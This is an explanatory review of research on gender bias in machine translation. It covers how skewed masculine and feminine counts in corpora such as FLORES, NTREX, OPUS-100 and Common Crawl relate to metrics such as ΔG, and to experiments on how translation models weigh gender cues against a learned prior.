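# Does gender-imbalanced data make machine translation work better for one gender?

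## What does it mean for a translation system to do better for one gender?

Machine translation systems learn from very large collections of text, in which masculine words for people tend to outnumber feminine ones. In *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) suggested that unbalanced datasets "may indirectly optimize our systems towards outperforming one gender over the others". The researchers, who work at Meta, built a tool that counts nouns such as "father" and "woman" in 55 languages, and ran it on web text and two standard test sets. They did not train or score any translation systems, so their suggestion is a hypothesis.

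Skewed training data may make a system perform worse for some groups, and skewed test data may lead designers to release a system that favours one group. To test either idea, researchers need a definition of "worse for one gender", and they have used several.

### How a system learns, and how developers score it

A conventional neural translation system is a network with many millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on sentences paired with their translations. For each pair, the network assigns a probability to every word of the translation, given the source sentence and the translated words before it. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise those probabilities. The network learns from these pairs, rather than from a written rule, whether to translate "nurse" into Italian as *infermiera* (a woman) or *infermiere* (a man).

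Large language models now lead the field in translation, and they learn somewhat differently. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) explain in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* that these models train mostly on text in single languages, and that translation becomes one of their many tasks after further training on instructions. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) add in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* that developers disclose little about what the text contains, so ensuring its quality is nearly impossible.

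Developers judge a translation system by running it on a test set of sentences they kept out of training, usually paired with reference translations by a person. The standard score has long been BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference. Developers treat a system with a higher BLEU score as better, and often use the score to choose between versions.

### Why English forces a choice

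Gender means several things here. Grammatical gender sorts words into classes that control the form of the words around them. Italian *il libro*, "the book", is masculine, though it has nothing to do with men. Semantic gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "woman" or "father", and English has it even though English nouns have no grammatical gender. The two do not always match, as in German *Mädchen*, "girl", which is grammatically neuter. Social gender concerns identity and cultural norms, and a text gives only indirect evidence of it. Muller and colleagues counted words with semantic gender as a proxy for social gender.

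Languages differ in how much a speaker has to express gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2021 survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, sorts them into three types. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, mark gender in a few words such as "sister" and use the same pronoun for "he" and "she". English marks gender in pronouns as well. Spanish, Italian and Arabic have grammatical gender, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms must agree in gender with the noun or the person.

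An English sentence can leave a person's gender unstated where an Italian or Spanish one has to specify it. "The doctor" becomes *el doctor* or *la doctora* in Spanish. In Italian, "I have become a student" becomes *sono diventato uno studente* if a man is speaking and *sono diventata una studentessa* if a woman is, with three words changing. Translators can sometimes avoid specifying gender. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) point out in *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, that some Italian adjectives, such as *sensibili* ("sensitive"), have one form for both genders. But a translator can't always find such a word, and training a system on ordinary translations does not specifically teach it to prefer one.

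### When a wrong gender is an error

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the running example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" most naturally refers to the doctor, so the source makes the doctor's gender clear. A Spanish translation with the masculine *el doctor* is therefore wrong because it contradicts that cue.

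The nurse's gender is ambiguous, so *la enfermera* and *el enfermero* are equally faithful, and neither can be marked right or wrong for gender. Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the character a man or a woman, as Savoldi and colleagues recount in their survey.

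When a sentence gives no cue to a person's gender, researchers can measure which gender the system produces by default. Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in a set of test sentences with "they", translated the sentences into Italian, and counted how often the occupation came out masculine or feminine. They write that without a cue "there is no notion of correctness", and they call the resulting split the model's "Prior Bias". A system that produces the masculine 85 times in 100 has a strong masculine default, but this alone doesn't show that it is less accurate for women.

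A masculine default becomes an accuracy gap when the writer's gender is known. If a woman types "I am happy" and gets the masculine *sono contento*, the translation is wrong, even though her text didn't indicate her gender. A system with a strong masculine default will be right for most men who type that sentence and wrong for most women, so it seems fair to say that it serves women worse. This still differs from ignoring "her" in the source text, because better training might teach a system to use a pronoun but can't reveal an anonymous writer's gender.

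Some ambiguity also comes from testing sentences in isolation, as 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues did. A sentence about a doctor may give no gender cue on its own but be clear in a document that called the doctor "she" a paragraph earlier.

### Whose translation gets worse

"One gender" can refer to different sets of people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020), a paper on classifying gendered language, distinguishes the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. For translation, it is useful to distinguish the people mentioned in a text, the people who write it and the people who speak it.

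For people mentioned in a text, a typical failure is translating a woman doctor as a man. Writers can lose out even when every gendered word is correct, because the translation may not preserve their style. *You Sound Just Like Your Father* (Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari, 2020) tested whether commercial translation makes authors sound older and more male than they do in the original. For speakers, a system that translates directly from audio can use the pitch of the voice, which a transcript omits, to choose between the masculine *contento* and the feminine *contenta*.

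Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, note that a voice can mislead about a speaker's gender for transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. They therefore labelled the speakers in a collection of recorded talks by the pronouns in each speaker's public profile.

We need to treat these groups separately because a dataset can be balanced for one and skewed for another. For example, men may give most of the speeches in a corpus but talk mainly about women. Evidence that a system translates women's speech worse than men's would not show that it also translates sentences about women worse than sentences about men.

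Most of the research also recognises only two genders, including 105 of the 133 papers covered in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues. This leaves out people who use singular "they" or newer pronouns such as "xe", as well as neutral translations and the new endings that some speakers of Spanish and Italian use to avoid the masculine and feminine forms, as in Spanish *niñe* for *niño* or *niña* ("child"). Nearly everyone measures the gender gap as the difference between a masculine score and a feminine one, so a system could close the gap and still get every non-binary person wrong.

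### The measures

Gender accuracy is the share of gendered words that a system translates with the gender indicated by the source text or the speaker. An overall figure can hide a difference in accuracy between genders. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, a system that always produces the masculine scores 50%, about the same as one that picks at random.

Researchers therefore also compute an F1 score for each gender. F1 combines precision and recall. For the feminine, precision is the share of the system's feminine outputs that should have been feminine, and recall is the share of the women in the test whom the system rendered as feminine. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

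F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Stanovsky and colleagues define ΔG as the F1 score for masculine cases minus the F1 score for feminine cases. Suppose a test has 100 sentences about men and 100 about women, with these invented results:

| | Masculine output | Feminine output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 90 | 10 |
| 100 women | 50 | 50 |

Masculine recall is 90%, precision is 64% because 50 of the 140 masculine outputs refer to women, and F1 is 75. Feminine recall is 50%, precision is 83% (50 of 60), and F1 is 62.5. ΔG is 75 − 62.5 = 12.5 points.

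The system got 90% of the men and 50% of the women right, a difference of 40 points, but ΔG is less than a third of that. This is because each woman the system translates as a man also lowers the masculine score, by reducing its precision. A system with a modest ΔG can therefore give one gender the correct form much more often than the other. A system with a ΔG of zero can still be poor, because random guessing also produces a ΔG of zero.

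ΔS is the F1 score for stereotypical role assignments (such as a female nurse) minus the score for anti-stereotypical ones (such as a male nurse). A system can have a ΔG of zero and the largest possible ΔS. For example, if it translates every nurse as a woman and every doctor as a man, whatever the pronoun, its errors against men and women cancel out in ΔG on a fully balanced test, but ΔS is at its maximum. ΔG is the closer match to the 2023 hypothesis, which is about one gender doing better overall.

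BLEU is a poor measure of this because it treats all errors alike, and gendered words are rare even in texts that researchers picked for containing them. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) reports about 2,000 in a test set of some 30,000 words. A system could get many of them wrong with little effect on its score. BLEU scores for male and female speakers can also differ for reasons unrelated to gender marking, such as one group's sentences being harder to translate.

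### WinoMT and MuST-SHE

Much of the evidence comes from two test sets. One is WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues assembled from Winogender and WinoBias, two earlier English collections built to test whether software links a pronoun to the right person. It has 3,888 sentences, of which a little over 1,820 have a male referent, about the same number have a female one, and 240 are neutral. Each sentence mentions people by their roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. Most of the sentences are also labelled stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, a division made for WinoBias using US labour statistics.

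WinoMT needs no reference translations. A researcher translates all the sentences, uses an alignment program to find the word that corresponds to, say, "doctor", and identifies its gender with a program that analyses word forms. Both steps can fail. For example, French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel, which hides the gender. When Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples, the automatic labels agreed with the human ones 87% of the time on average, compared with 90% agreement between two humans. If the program detects no gender, the sentence counts as an error. Manna and colleagues found that this happened in 9% to 13% of sentences for the three models they tested, so some of the errors counted on WinoMT may not be gender errors.

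Manna and colleagues also use a stricter score, minimal pair accuracy. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and a system gets credit only if it gets both right. A system that always translates librarians as women gets no credit for the librarian pairs.

The sentences in WinoMT are artificial and repetitive, and some are more ambiguous than their labels imply. In the example above, "her" could refer to an unmentioned patient. However, WinoMT allows controlled comparisons because the same occupations appear with both pronouns.

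MuST-SHE trades that control for real language. Bentivogli and colleagues drew it from TED talks, with roughly 1,000 items per language pair, each consisting of the audio, an English transcript and a translation. They began with Italian and French and later added Spanish. Masculine and feminine forms are close to equal in number, and every item belongs to one of two categories:

- In Category 1 the only cue is the speaker. "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" becomes *sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* for a woman and *sono nato e cresciuto* for a man.
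- In Category 2 the cue is in the words, such as "she", "his" or "mom". In about half of these items the speaker's gender differs from that of the person mentioned, so a system that simply follows the voice will go wrong.

A text-only system has the information it needs to determine gender in Category 2 but not in Category 1, so its Category 1 score measures which gender it defaults to.

For every reference translation, Bentivogli and colleagues wrote a "wrong" version with each gendered word switched to the opposite gender. They scored the output against both versions and used the difference as an indicator of how well the system handles gender. Gaido and colleagues split this measure in two because a low score could mean either the wrong gender or a different word. Term coverage is the share of the annotated words that the system produces in either gender, and gender accuracy is the share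 of those produced words that have the correct gender. Gender accuracy below 50% means the system produces the wrong gender more often than the right one. The official scoring script reports both figures, as *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) describes.

In the tests by Gaido and colleagues, coverage ranged from about half to just under two thirds, so the accuracy figures left out more than a third of the gendered words. Many of the omissions were harmless. For example, where the reference had *eletta* ("elected", feminine), two systems produced *selezionata* ("selected", also feminine), which has the right gender but is not counted. WinoMT counts an undetected gender as a mistake, while MuST-SHE leaves an unmatched word out of the calculation, so accuracy scores on the two are not comparable.

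## How unbalanced are the texts used to train and test translation systems?

Masculine forms outnumber feminine ones in most of the texts researchers have counted, but the ratio depends heavily on what they count. In English web text, masculine words like "father" and feminine words like "mother" appear nearly equally often, but German job titles in a widely used translation corpus are masculine almost ten times as often as feminine.

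### Person nouns in 55 languages

Muller and colleagues sorted about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "man", "mother" and "person", into masculine, feminine and unspecified classes. Native speakers of the other languages translated the list, added inflected forms where their language has them, and classified each word again. "Grandfathers" is masculine in English, but Spanish *abuelos* can also mean "grandparents", so it belongs to both the masculine and the unspecified class.

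The tool uses a word list to count the words of each class in a text, then divides each count by the text's total number of words. "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count because "mother" is on the list. The list doesn't include "nurse" or any pronouns.

Muller and colleagues examined two test sets: FLORES-200, which consists of sentences based on Wikipedia, and NTREX-128, which has 1,997 sentences from news stories. Both were translated from English into over a hundred languages. They also sampled 100,000 web documents per language from Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. The figures below are percentages of all words.

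| | Feminine | Masculine | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, English | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.379 |
| FLORES, average of languages | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.302 |
| NTREX, English | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.379 |
| NTREX, average of languages | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.329 |
| Common Crawl, English | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.243 |
| Common Crawl, average of languages | 0.212 | 0.260 | 0.251 |

Averaged across languages, masculine nouns outnumber feminine nouns in all three datasets, by roughly 12% to 24%. English is an exception, with nearly twice as many feminine as masculine nouns on FLORES and almost equal numbers on Common Crawl. Feminine nouns are more common in more than half of the languages on FLORES, but a few languages with far more masculine nouns, such as Mongolian (0.874% masculine against 0.274% feminine), tip the average toward masculine.

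For NTREX, Muller and colleagues report that 30 of 45 languages lean masculine, counting only gaps larger than twice the standard error. This number looks too high. The 30 include Arabic, where the gap is about 55 masculine nouns against 54 feminine in a text of over 51,000 words. The cause seems to be mismatched units. The published tables give the gaps as percentages but the standard errors as fractions, which makes the errors look a hundred times smaller than they are. With both in the same units, fewer than 20 of the 45 languages meet the threshold.

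English is not one of them, with about 98 masculine nouns and 80 feminine ones. The feminine lead in English FLORES may also be due to chance, since it is based on about 28 feminine nouns and 15 masculine ones. Chance is much less of a worry for Common Crawl, where most samples contain millions of words.

The balance also depends on the kind of text. Lithuanian has more masculine than feminine nouns in the news sentences, but more feminine ones in the web text. But sixteen languages, including Spanish, French, Catalan and Italian, have more masculine nouns in all three datasets.

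### Sentences about men and sentences about women

In *GFST*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) instead counted whole sentences in five public corpora they used to train translation systems. They called an English sentence masculine if it had at least one masculine pronoun, no feminine pronoun and no word from a list of feminine nouns such as "sister" and "girl". They defined feminine sentences the same way, with the genders reversed. All other sentences went into a third group, including those that mention both men and women and those that mention nobody.

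| English into | Sentence pairs | Feminine | Masculine | Neither | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.2 million | 0.7% | 4.8% | 94.5% | 6.9 |
| French | 35.7 million | 0.9% | 3.1% | 96.0% | 3.4 |
| Hebrew | 180,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% | 2.6 |
| Italian | 161,000 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% | 2.6 |
| Russian | 1.6 million | 0.5% | 2.4% | 97.1% | 4.8 |

The masculine lead is much clearer here than in the noun counts. The two small corpora, both from TED talks, are the least skewed. But a large corpus can be skewed and still contain many feminine examples. The German corpus is the most skewed, yet it has about 36,000 feminine sentences, roughly ten times as many as the Hebrew one.

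Choubey and colleagues sorted the sentences by their English side and classified more than 90% of each corpus as specific to neither gender. "I am a doctor" counts as neither in English, but its German or Italian translation will usually have a gender, so their count can't detect any skew in how such sentences are translated.

### Job titles and other gendered words

Counts on the target side show the largest imbalance. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) took 40 occupations, half done mostly by men and half mostly by women according to US labour statistics. Native speakers supplied masculine and feminine translations, such as German *Arzt* and *Ärztin* for "doctor". The researchers then looked for these forms in OPUS-100, a collection of film subtitles, software documentation, religious texts and other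 material with about a million sentence pairs per language.

In German, they found 1,351 feminine forms and only 7 neutral ones with the ending "\*in", as in "Mechaniker\*in". They report a ratio of about 1 neutral to 193 feminine to 1,845 masculine, which implies nearly 13,000 masculine forms. Masculine forms outnumber feminine ones by almost ten to one, even though women are the majority in half of these occupations, at least in the United States.

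The age of the texts probably explains some of the shortage of neutral forms. In *Of stars and colons*, Ochs and Ruediger (2025) studied about 1.2 billion words of German press text and found that spellings with an asterisk or a colon became the dominant inclusive forms only after 2019. By then, German law had added a third gender option to the civil register. OPUS-100 came out in 2020, so most of its text must be older than the change in spelling.

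The skew extends beyond job titles. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compares the gendered words in MuST-SHE, which include adjectives and participles, with the training data of a speech translation system. In 400 of 453 Spanish examples, the masculine form was more frequent in the training data. MuST-SHE is close to balanced, so the system was tested on a much more even mix of masculine and feminine forms than it was trained on.

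### Why the counts disagree

Two invented sentences show how the same text can look feminine, masculine or neither:

| | Person and kinship nouns | Sentences sorted by pronoun | German job titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My mother needs a doctor." (*Meine Mutter braucht einen Arzt.*) | 1 feminine | neither | 1 masculine |
| "The doctor said he was tired." (*Der Arzt sagte, er sei müde.*) | none | masculine | 1 masculine |

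Kinship words are fairly balanced, because people have mothers about as often as they have fathers. Pronouns skew more towards men, because a text repeats them for whoever it is about. A long article about a male scientist may call him "he" fifty times without adding to the count of gendered nouns. Job titles in a language like German add to the imbalance, because the masculine form is also used for people whose gender is unknown, as in a sentence about a mother who needs a doctor.

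The measured imbalance therefore depends on the language counted as much as on the words chosen. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) found 4 to 6 masculine words for every feminine one in four Spanish corpora. In the English translations of the same corpora, the ratio ranged from 1:1 to 3.5:1. For Spanish, they asked a language model to find every noun and pronoun, say whether it refers to a person, and give its grammatical gender. For English, they used a short list of words such as "he", "woman" and "boys", so some of the difference comes from the method.

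The data from Muller and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a more consistent method. Multiplying their percentages by the length of each text gives the approximate number of nouns the tool found:

| | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES, English | 28 | 15 |
| FLORES, Spanish | 28 | 54 |
| NTREX, English | 80 | 98 |
| NTREX, Spanish | 85 | 156 |

The Spanish sentences are translations of the English ones, so they are about the same people. From English to Spanish, the number of feminine nouns hardly changes, but the number of masculine nouns rises by more than half on NTREX and more than triples on FLORES. In the English version of FLORES, feminine nouns outnumber masculine ones, while the reverse is true in the Spanish version. A developer who checked only the English side would conclude that FLORES favours women.

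### Where the masculine forms come from

Part of the skew arises because people write about men more. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that about 75% of the pronouns in Wikipedia biographies are masculine and 25% are feminine. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) reports that 79.1% of third-person pronouns in a Dutch corpus of a million words are masculine and none are gender-neutral. The Dutch figure somewhat overstates references to men, because *hij* ("he") can also refer to many objects. Developers train translation systems on similar material, though these texts are not the training data of any particular system.

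Another part of the imbalance comes from grammar. Many languages use the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, a convention called the masculine generic. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models*, give the French examples *les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier* ("the students took part in the workshop"), where some of the students may be women, and *un athlète doit s'entraîner* ("an athlete has to train"), which applies to any athlete. German speakers can also use the feminine *Wissenschaftlerinnen* for scientists in general, but *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (2024) describes such feminine generics as very rare compared with masculine ones.

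It is debatable whether these forms should count as masculine. If *doctores* in a Spanish text means doctors of both genders, a ratio of 6 to 1 exaggerates how much more the text is about men. Derner and colleagues count them as masculine anyway, arguing that Spanish speakers can, and increasingly do, name both groups, as in *doctoras y doctores*.

There is also evidence that readers don't take the masculine as neutral. Doyen and Todirascu describe a 2008 experiment in which people read about a group of workers and then judged whether a sentence about some of them, such as the women, was a sensible continuation. English speakers relied on the gender stereotype of the job. French and German speakers, who had read a masculine plural, tended to picture men even for jobs like beautician.

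For translation I think the case for counting them is stronger than it is for describing what a text is about.

A system learns from the form in the training text, regardless of what the writer meant, so each generic *doctores* is another example of "doctors" translated as a masculine word.

Translators also add to the skew. One English headline in NTREX reports that a shark injured a "13-year-old". The Spanish translator wrote *un niño de 13 años* (a 13-year-old boy), and the Catalan translator made the same choice. They may have known from the full article that the child was a boy, in which case the translations are accurate. But the English headline doesn't indicate the child's gender, so anyone who trains or tests a system on single sentences treats the masculine as the correct translation of an ambiguous source.

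Choubey and colleagues use the term "label bias" for this, and also for training translations that get a stated gender wrong. The second kind of error can enter when developers add machine translations to their training data, a common practice. In one example, their own system translated a passenger held for using "her phone" as a man in German. They checked a small sample of the system's German output by hand and found that it had lost the gender in 8% of the feminine sentences and 4% of the masculine ones. A developer who trained a new system on this output without filtering it would be including more wrong translations of women than of men.

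### What word lists get wrong

Counting words from a list ignores context, so it miscounts words with several meanings. Spanish *padres* can mean "fathers" or "parents", so a sentence about someone's parents can raise the masculine count. Some of the extra masculine nouns in the Spanish test sets are probably of this kind. In Vietnamese, *ba* means both "father" and "three". In an example from Muller and colleagues, a sentence about a pharmacy chain sold "three years ago" adds one to the masculine count. Vietnamese has one of the largest masculine leads on NTREX, 0.633% against 0.146%, and it's hard to tell how much of that lead comes from *ba* used as a number.

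Lists also miss words. In languages such as Zulu and Estonian, a noun can take many endings or fuse with its neighbours, and a list can't hold every form. This is why the Estonian translators supplied about seven times as many entries as the average. In Korean, the tool found a listed noun in only about 2% of samples, compared with 46% of the Vietnamese sentences in NTREX. For these reasons, Muller and colleagues warn against comparing percentages across languages. Comparing masculine and feminine counts within one language is safer, although a word like *ba* can distort that too.

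Derner and colleagues asked a language model to read each sentence, which avoids the problem with *ba* and distinguishes people from objects. Their method doesn't determine whether a masculine plural refers to men, and by design it counts all masculine plurals as masculine.

### Language models and commercial systems

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few large language models whose training data outsiders can inspect. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined the roughly 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses used in its fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The data contained 7.7% more female nouns and pronouns than male ones. But when they used a classifier to label the gender of people mentioned in 15 occupations, most of the occupations came out predominantly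 male.

A dataset can therefore contain more feminine than masculine words overall and still show mostly men in its references to work. The balance within occupations probably matters more for translation, because the choice between *doctor* and *doctora* depends on how masculine and feminine forms appear with that occupation. A surplus of "she" elsewhere may do little to help. The fine-tuning data is also only a small part of what OLMo 3 learned from, and most of it is unrelated to translation.

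Text written by other models is a growing part of training data, and it also has a gender skew. Doyen and Todirascu asked six language models general questions in French. About 28% of the responses contained masculine generics when the questions had none, compared with about 79% when the questions contained them.

None of the counts in this section come from the private data behind a commercial translation service. Choubey and colleagues mostly worked at Amazon, but they counted public corpora. Some companies have released partial information about their language models. Muller and colleagues note that the reports on Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 discuss how often gendered terms appear in the training text. But for most commercial systems, outsiders don't know the ratio of masculine to feminine forms in the training data, how much of the text is machine-translated, or whether the developers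 rebalanced it.

Eluz and colleagues propose estimating the gender balance of training text indirectly, from how a translation system splits words. Systems break rare words into pieces and tend to keep common words whole, and developers usually set these divisions using the training text. If a system keeps the German word *Arzt* (male doctor) whole but splits *Ärztin* (female doctor) into several pieces, the feminine form was probably rarer in training. Eluz and colleagues found that feminine job titles split into more pieces than masculine ones in German, Spanish and Hebrew, and that words with more pieces were generally less frequent in OPUS-100. The method needs only the system's vocabulary, which some developers publish even when they keep the training text private. The estimate is rough because German feminine forms are usually longer than masculine ones and might split more often for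 that reason alone.

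## How could unbalanced training data make a system less accurate for one gender?

A translation system can translate women's job titles correctly even if its training corpus has ten masculine titles for every feminine one. If an English sentence refers to a doctor as "she", the system has the information it needs to choose the German *Ärztin* (female doctor), however rare that word is. The imbalance makes the system less accurate for women only if training makes it favor the more frequent masculine forms strongly enough to override that cue. The mathematics of training shows how this could happen, and experiments on real systems have measured the extent of the problem.

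### What training minimises

Developers usually raise the probabilities of the correct words by minimising cross-entropy, the average loss over all the words in the data. The loss on a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave it. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

Suppose the data contain many translations of "doctor", nine masculine for every feminine one. The average loss over them is

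L = 0.9 × (average loss on masculine examples) + 0.1 × (average loss on feminine examples)

Each gender's weight in the overall loss is its share of the examples. With nine masculine examples for every feminine one, lowering the average loss on the masculine examples reduces the overall loss nine times as much as lowering it by the same amount on the feminine ones.

In the simplest case, the source has no gender cue and the system must give the feminine form one fixed probability *q*. Its average loss is −0.9 log(1 − *q*) − 0.1 log *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 0.1, the feminine share of the data. Each training example pushes the system towards the correct form, and the size of the push is 1 minus the probability that form already has. At *q* = 0.1, nine masculine examples push by 0.1 each and one feminine example pushes back by 0.9, so they cancel. A system that gave both forms a probability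 of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.33 at *q* = 0.1.

Training on skewed data gives the system a prior, or a preference for one gender before it processes any cues in the text. If the system always chooses the most likely word, a 90% preference for masculine forms produces a masculine form every time there is no cue.

### How the prior combines with a cue

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023), a paper on classification with rare categories, states the standard result for a classifier that minimises cross-entropy perfectly. The probability it gives to an answer is proportional to how often that answer occurs in training, multiplied by how likely the input is given that answer. Dividing the feminine case by the masculine one gives

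odds of the feminine form = feminine-to-masculine ratio in training × strength of the cue

The strength of the cue is a likelihood ratio: how many times more often the cue appears with feminine forms than with masculine ones. With nine masculine forms to one feminine, a feminine cue of strength 4 gives odds of 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 0.31. A cue of strength 20 gives odds of 20/9 and a probability of 0.69. For a man, the ratio and the cue point the same way:

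| Strength of the cue | Woman: probability of the feminine form | System writes | Man: probability of the masculine form | System writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | masculine (wrong) | 0.97 | masculine (right) |
| 20 | 0.69 | feminine (right) | 0.99 | masculine (right) |

A feminine cue has to be stronger than 9 to change the output. With balanced training data, a cue stronger than 1 would be enough, and the cue of strength 4 would give the feminine form a probability of 0.80.

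When training data is skewed, a system can get the most training examples right by ignoring a weak cue to gender. Suppose 90% of the examples are masculine and a cue points to the right gender 80% of the time. A system that follows the cue gets 80% of the examples right, while one that always writes the masculine gets 90%. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, the first system still scores 80%, but the second scores only 50% because it gets every woman wrong.

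The strength of a cue depends on how the system has learned to use it. In "The doctor told the nurse that she was late", "she" might refer to either person. A system that registers only that "she" appears somewhere in the sentence has weak evidence about the doctor. In a clearer sentence, "she" is close to conclusive for a system that can reliably link pronouns to people. A cue of strength 1,000 gives the feminine form a probability of 0.99 even at odds of nine to one against it.

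Imbalance should therefore harm accuracy where cues are absent, weak or poorly learned, but not necessarily where the system uses them fully. This reasoning assumes an ideal learner. A real network's prior may not match the ratio in its data, and *Prior2Posterior* (2024), another paper on rare categories, argues for estimating a model's effective prior from its predictions instead of from the frequencies. The relevant ratio is also the one for a particular word in a particular context, which can be far from the ratio for the whole corpus.

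### Prior and cue in a real system

In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) come close to measuring the two parts separately. They translated 3,394 sentences of the form "The baker has finished his/her work" from French into English. French *son travail* can mean either "his work" or "her work", so the gender cue is in the subject, which is *la boulangère* for a woman and *le boulanger* for a man.

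They trained a translation system on 4.8 million sentence pairs. They also trained a language model, which predicts the next word from the previous ones, on the English half of the same data. The language model never sees the French, so its predictions give a rough idea of the prior. These are the average probabilities for sentences in which both the French article and the noun show gender:

| French subject | "his", without the source | "her", without the source | "his", with the source | "her", with the source |
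|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.278 | 0.216 |
| Masculine | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.589 | 0.037 |

Without the French, "his" leads "her" by about 7 to 1. A feminine subject cuts the lead to 1.3 to 1, which implies a cue strength of about 5.6. This is stronger than the masculine cue (about 2.2) but less than the 7 needed for "her" to draw level. These strengths are rough, because they come from dividing averages and the language model is a separate network with its own prior. "Her" narrowly led, by 0.248 to 0.213, when the article was feminine and the noun had only one form, as in *la cinéaste* ("the film-maker").

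"His" is only twice as common as "her" in the training data, so counting pronouns would have greatly underestimated the preference in these sentences. Perhaps the sentences about people's jobs use masculine pronouns more often than the rest of the corpus, or perhaps the language model exaggerates the skew.

The system used the right pronoun for 77% to 85% of masculine subjects but only 32% to 33% of feminine ones. Some of the errors were not caused by the prior. French *cafetière* can mean either a coffee maker or a woman who keeps a bar, and the system sometimes wrote "its" instead of "her".

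The system still had information about the subject's gender after reading the French sentence, but did not give it enough weight. Wisniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the gender from the network's internal representation of the other words in the sentence. At the last layer of the part that reads the French, the classifier was right 88% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

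Their explanation is that some training examples change the system more than others. A system that already favors "his" gets most masculine examples right without using the French, so those examples do little to teach it the link between *le boulanger* and "his". Feminine examples do teach this kind of link, but there are fewer of them. In a single training step on their test sentences, masculine sentences produced smaller adjustments than feminine ones, about 65% to 77% as large in the part of the network that reads the source.

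They then retrained the system with an extra penalty for choosing the wrong pronoun. Accuracy on feminine subjects rose by 2 to 3 points, and accuracy on masculine subjects hardly changed. This supports the explanation, but a gap of more than 40 points remained, so either the penalty was too weak or the small push from masculine examples is a minor part of the problem.

### Do systems use the cues they are given?

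Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, examined two large instruction-following models, Flan-T5 and mT0, as they translated WinoMT into Spanish and German. They used a technique called integrated gradients, which estimates how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. When the models wrongly translated a woman as a man, the pronoun had contributed about 14% less than when they got her right. For men there was no consistent difference. (The caption of their table implies the opposite sign for the 14%, so this reading relies on their text.)

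A model seems to need little information from the pronoun to produce a masculine translation. In German, Flan-T5 was correct for 80% of men in stereotypically male jobs, with an average pronoun contribution of 0.149. For women in stereotypically female jobs, the contribution was much higher, at 0.266, but accuracy was only 65%.

Attanasio and colleagues next gave Flan-T5 four sentences with correct human translations, chosen from cases where the pronoun had contributed least. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 72.2% and ΔG fell from 7.2 to 2.1. Four randomly chosen examples raised accuracy to only 68.9%. In German, accuracy rose by about two points and ΔG stayed the same.

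A prompt alone removed most of the Spanish ΔG, with no change to the training data. But it is unclear whether it did so by improving the use of pronouns. WinoMT sentences mention a second person whose gender is unstated, and in the best Spanish prompt's examples that person was always a woman, so the examples may only have weakened the masculine default.

Recent models give clearer evidence that a model can have a strong masculine default and still use gender cues well. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, tested language models before and after their developers tuned them for translation. In Spanish, the tuned model TowerPlus translated 92.8% of occupations as masculine when the source had no gender cue, the strongest default of the five models. It also had the best minimal pair accuracy, getting both the "he" and the "she" sentence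 right in 87.0% of pairs. Gemma2, the model it is built on, had a weaker default (87.4%) and got only 20.4% of pairs right.

Manna and colleagues also tested what happens when a model loses access to the cue. An attention head is a component that lets a network draw on other words in the text as it chooses the next one. They ranked each model's heads by how strongly they connected the pronoun to the translated occupation. They then switched off the top few and checked whether the model still preferred the right article, such as Italian *il* or *la*. They used only sentences the model had originally got right.

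In Italian, switching off 4 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model TowerInstruct flipped 74% of its feminine choices to masculine, but only 9.5% of its masculine choices to feminine. Switching off 7 of the 672 heads in TowerPlus flipped 27% of feminine choices and 0.6% of masculine ones. Switching off up to 20 randomly chosen heads changed very little.

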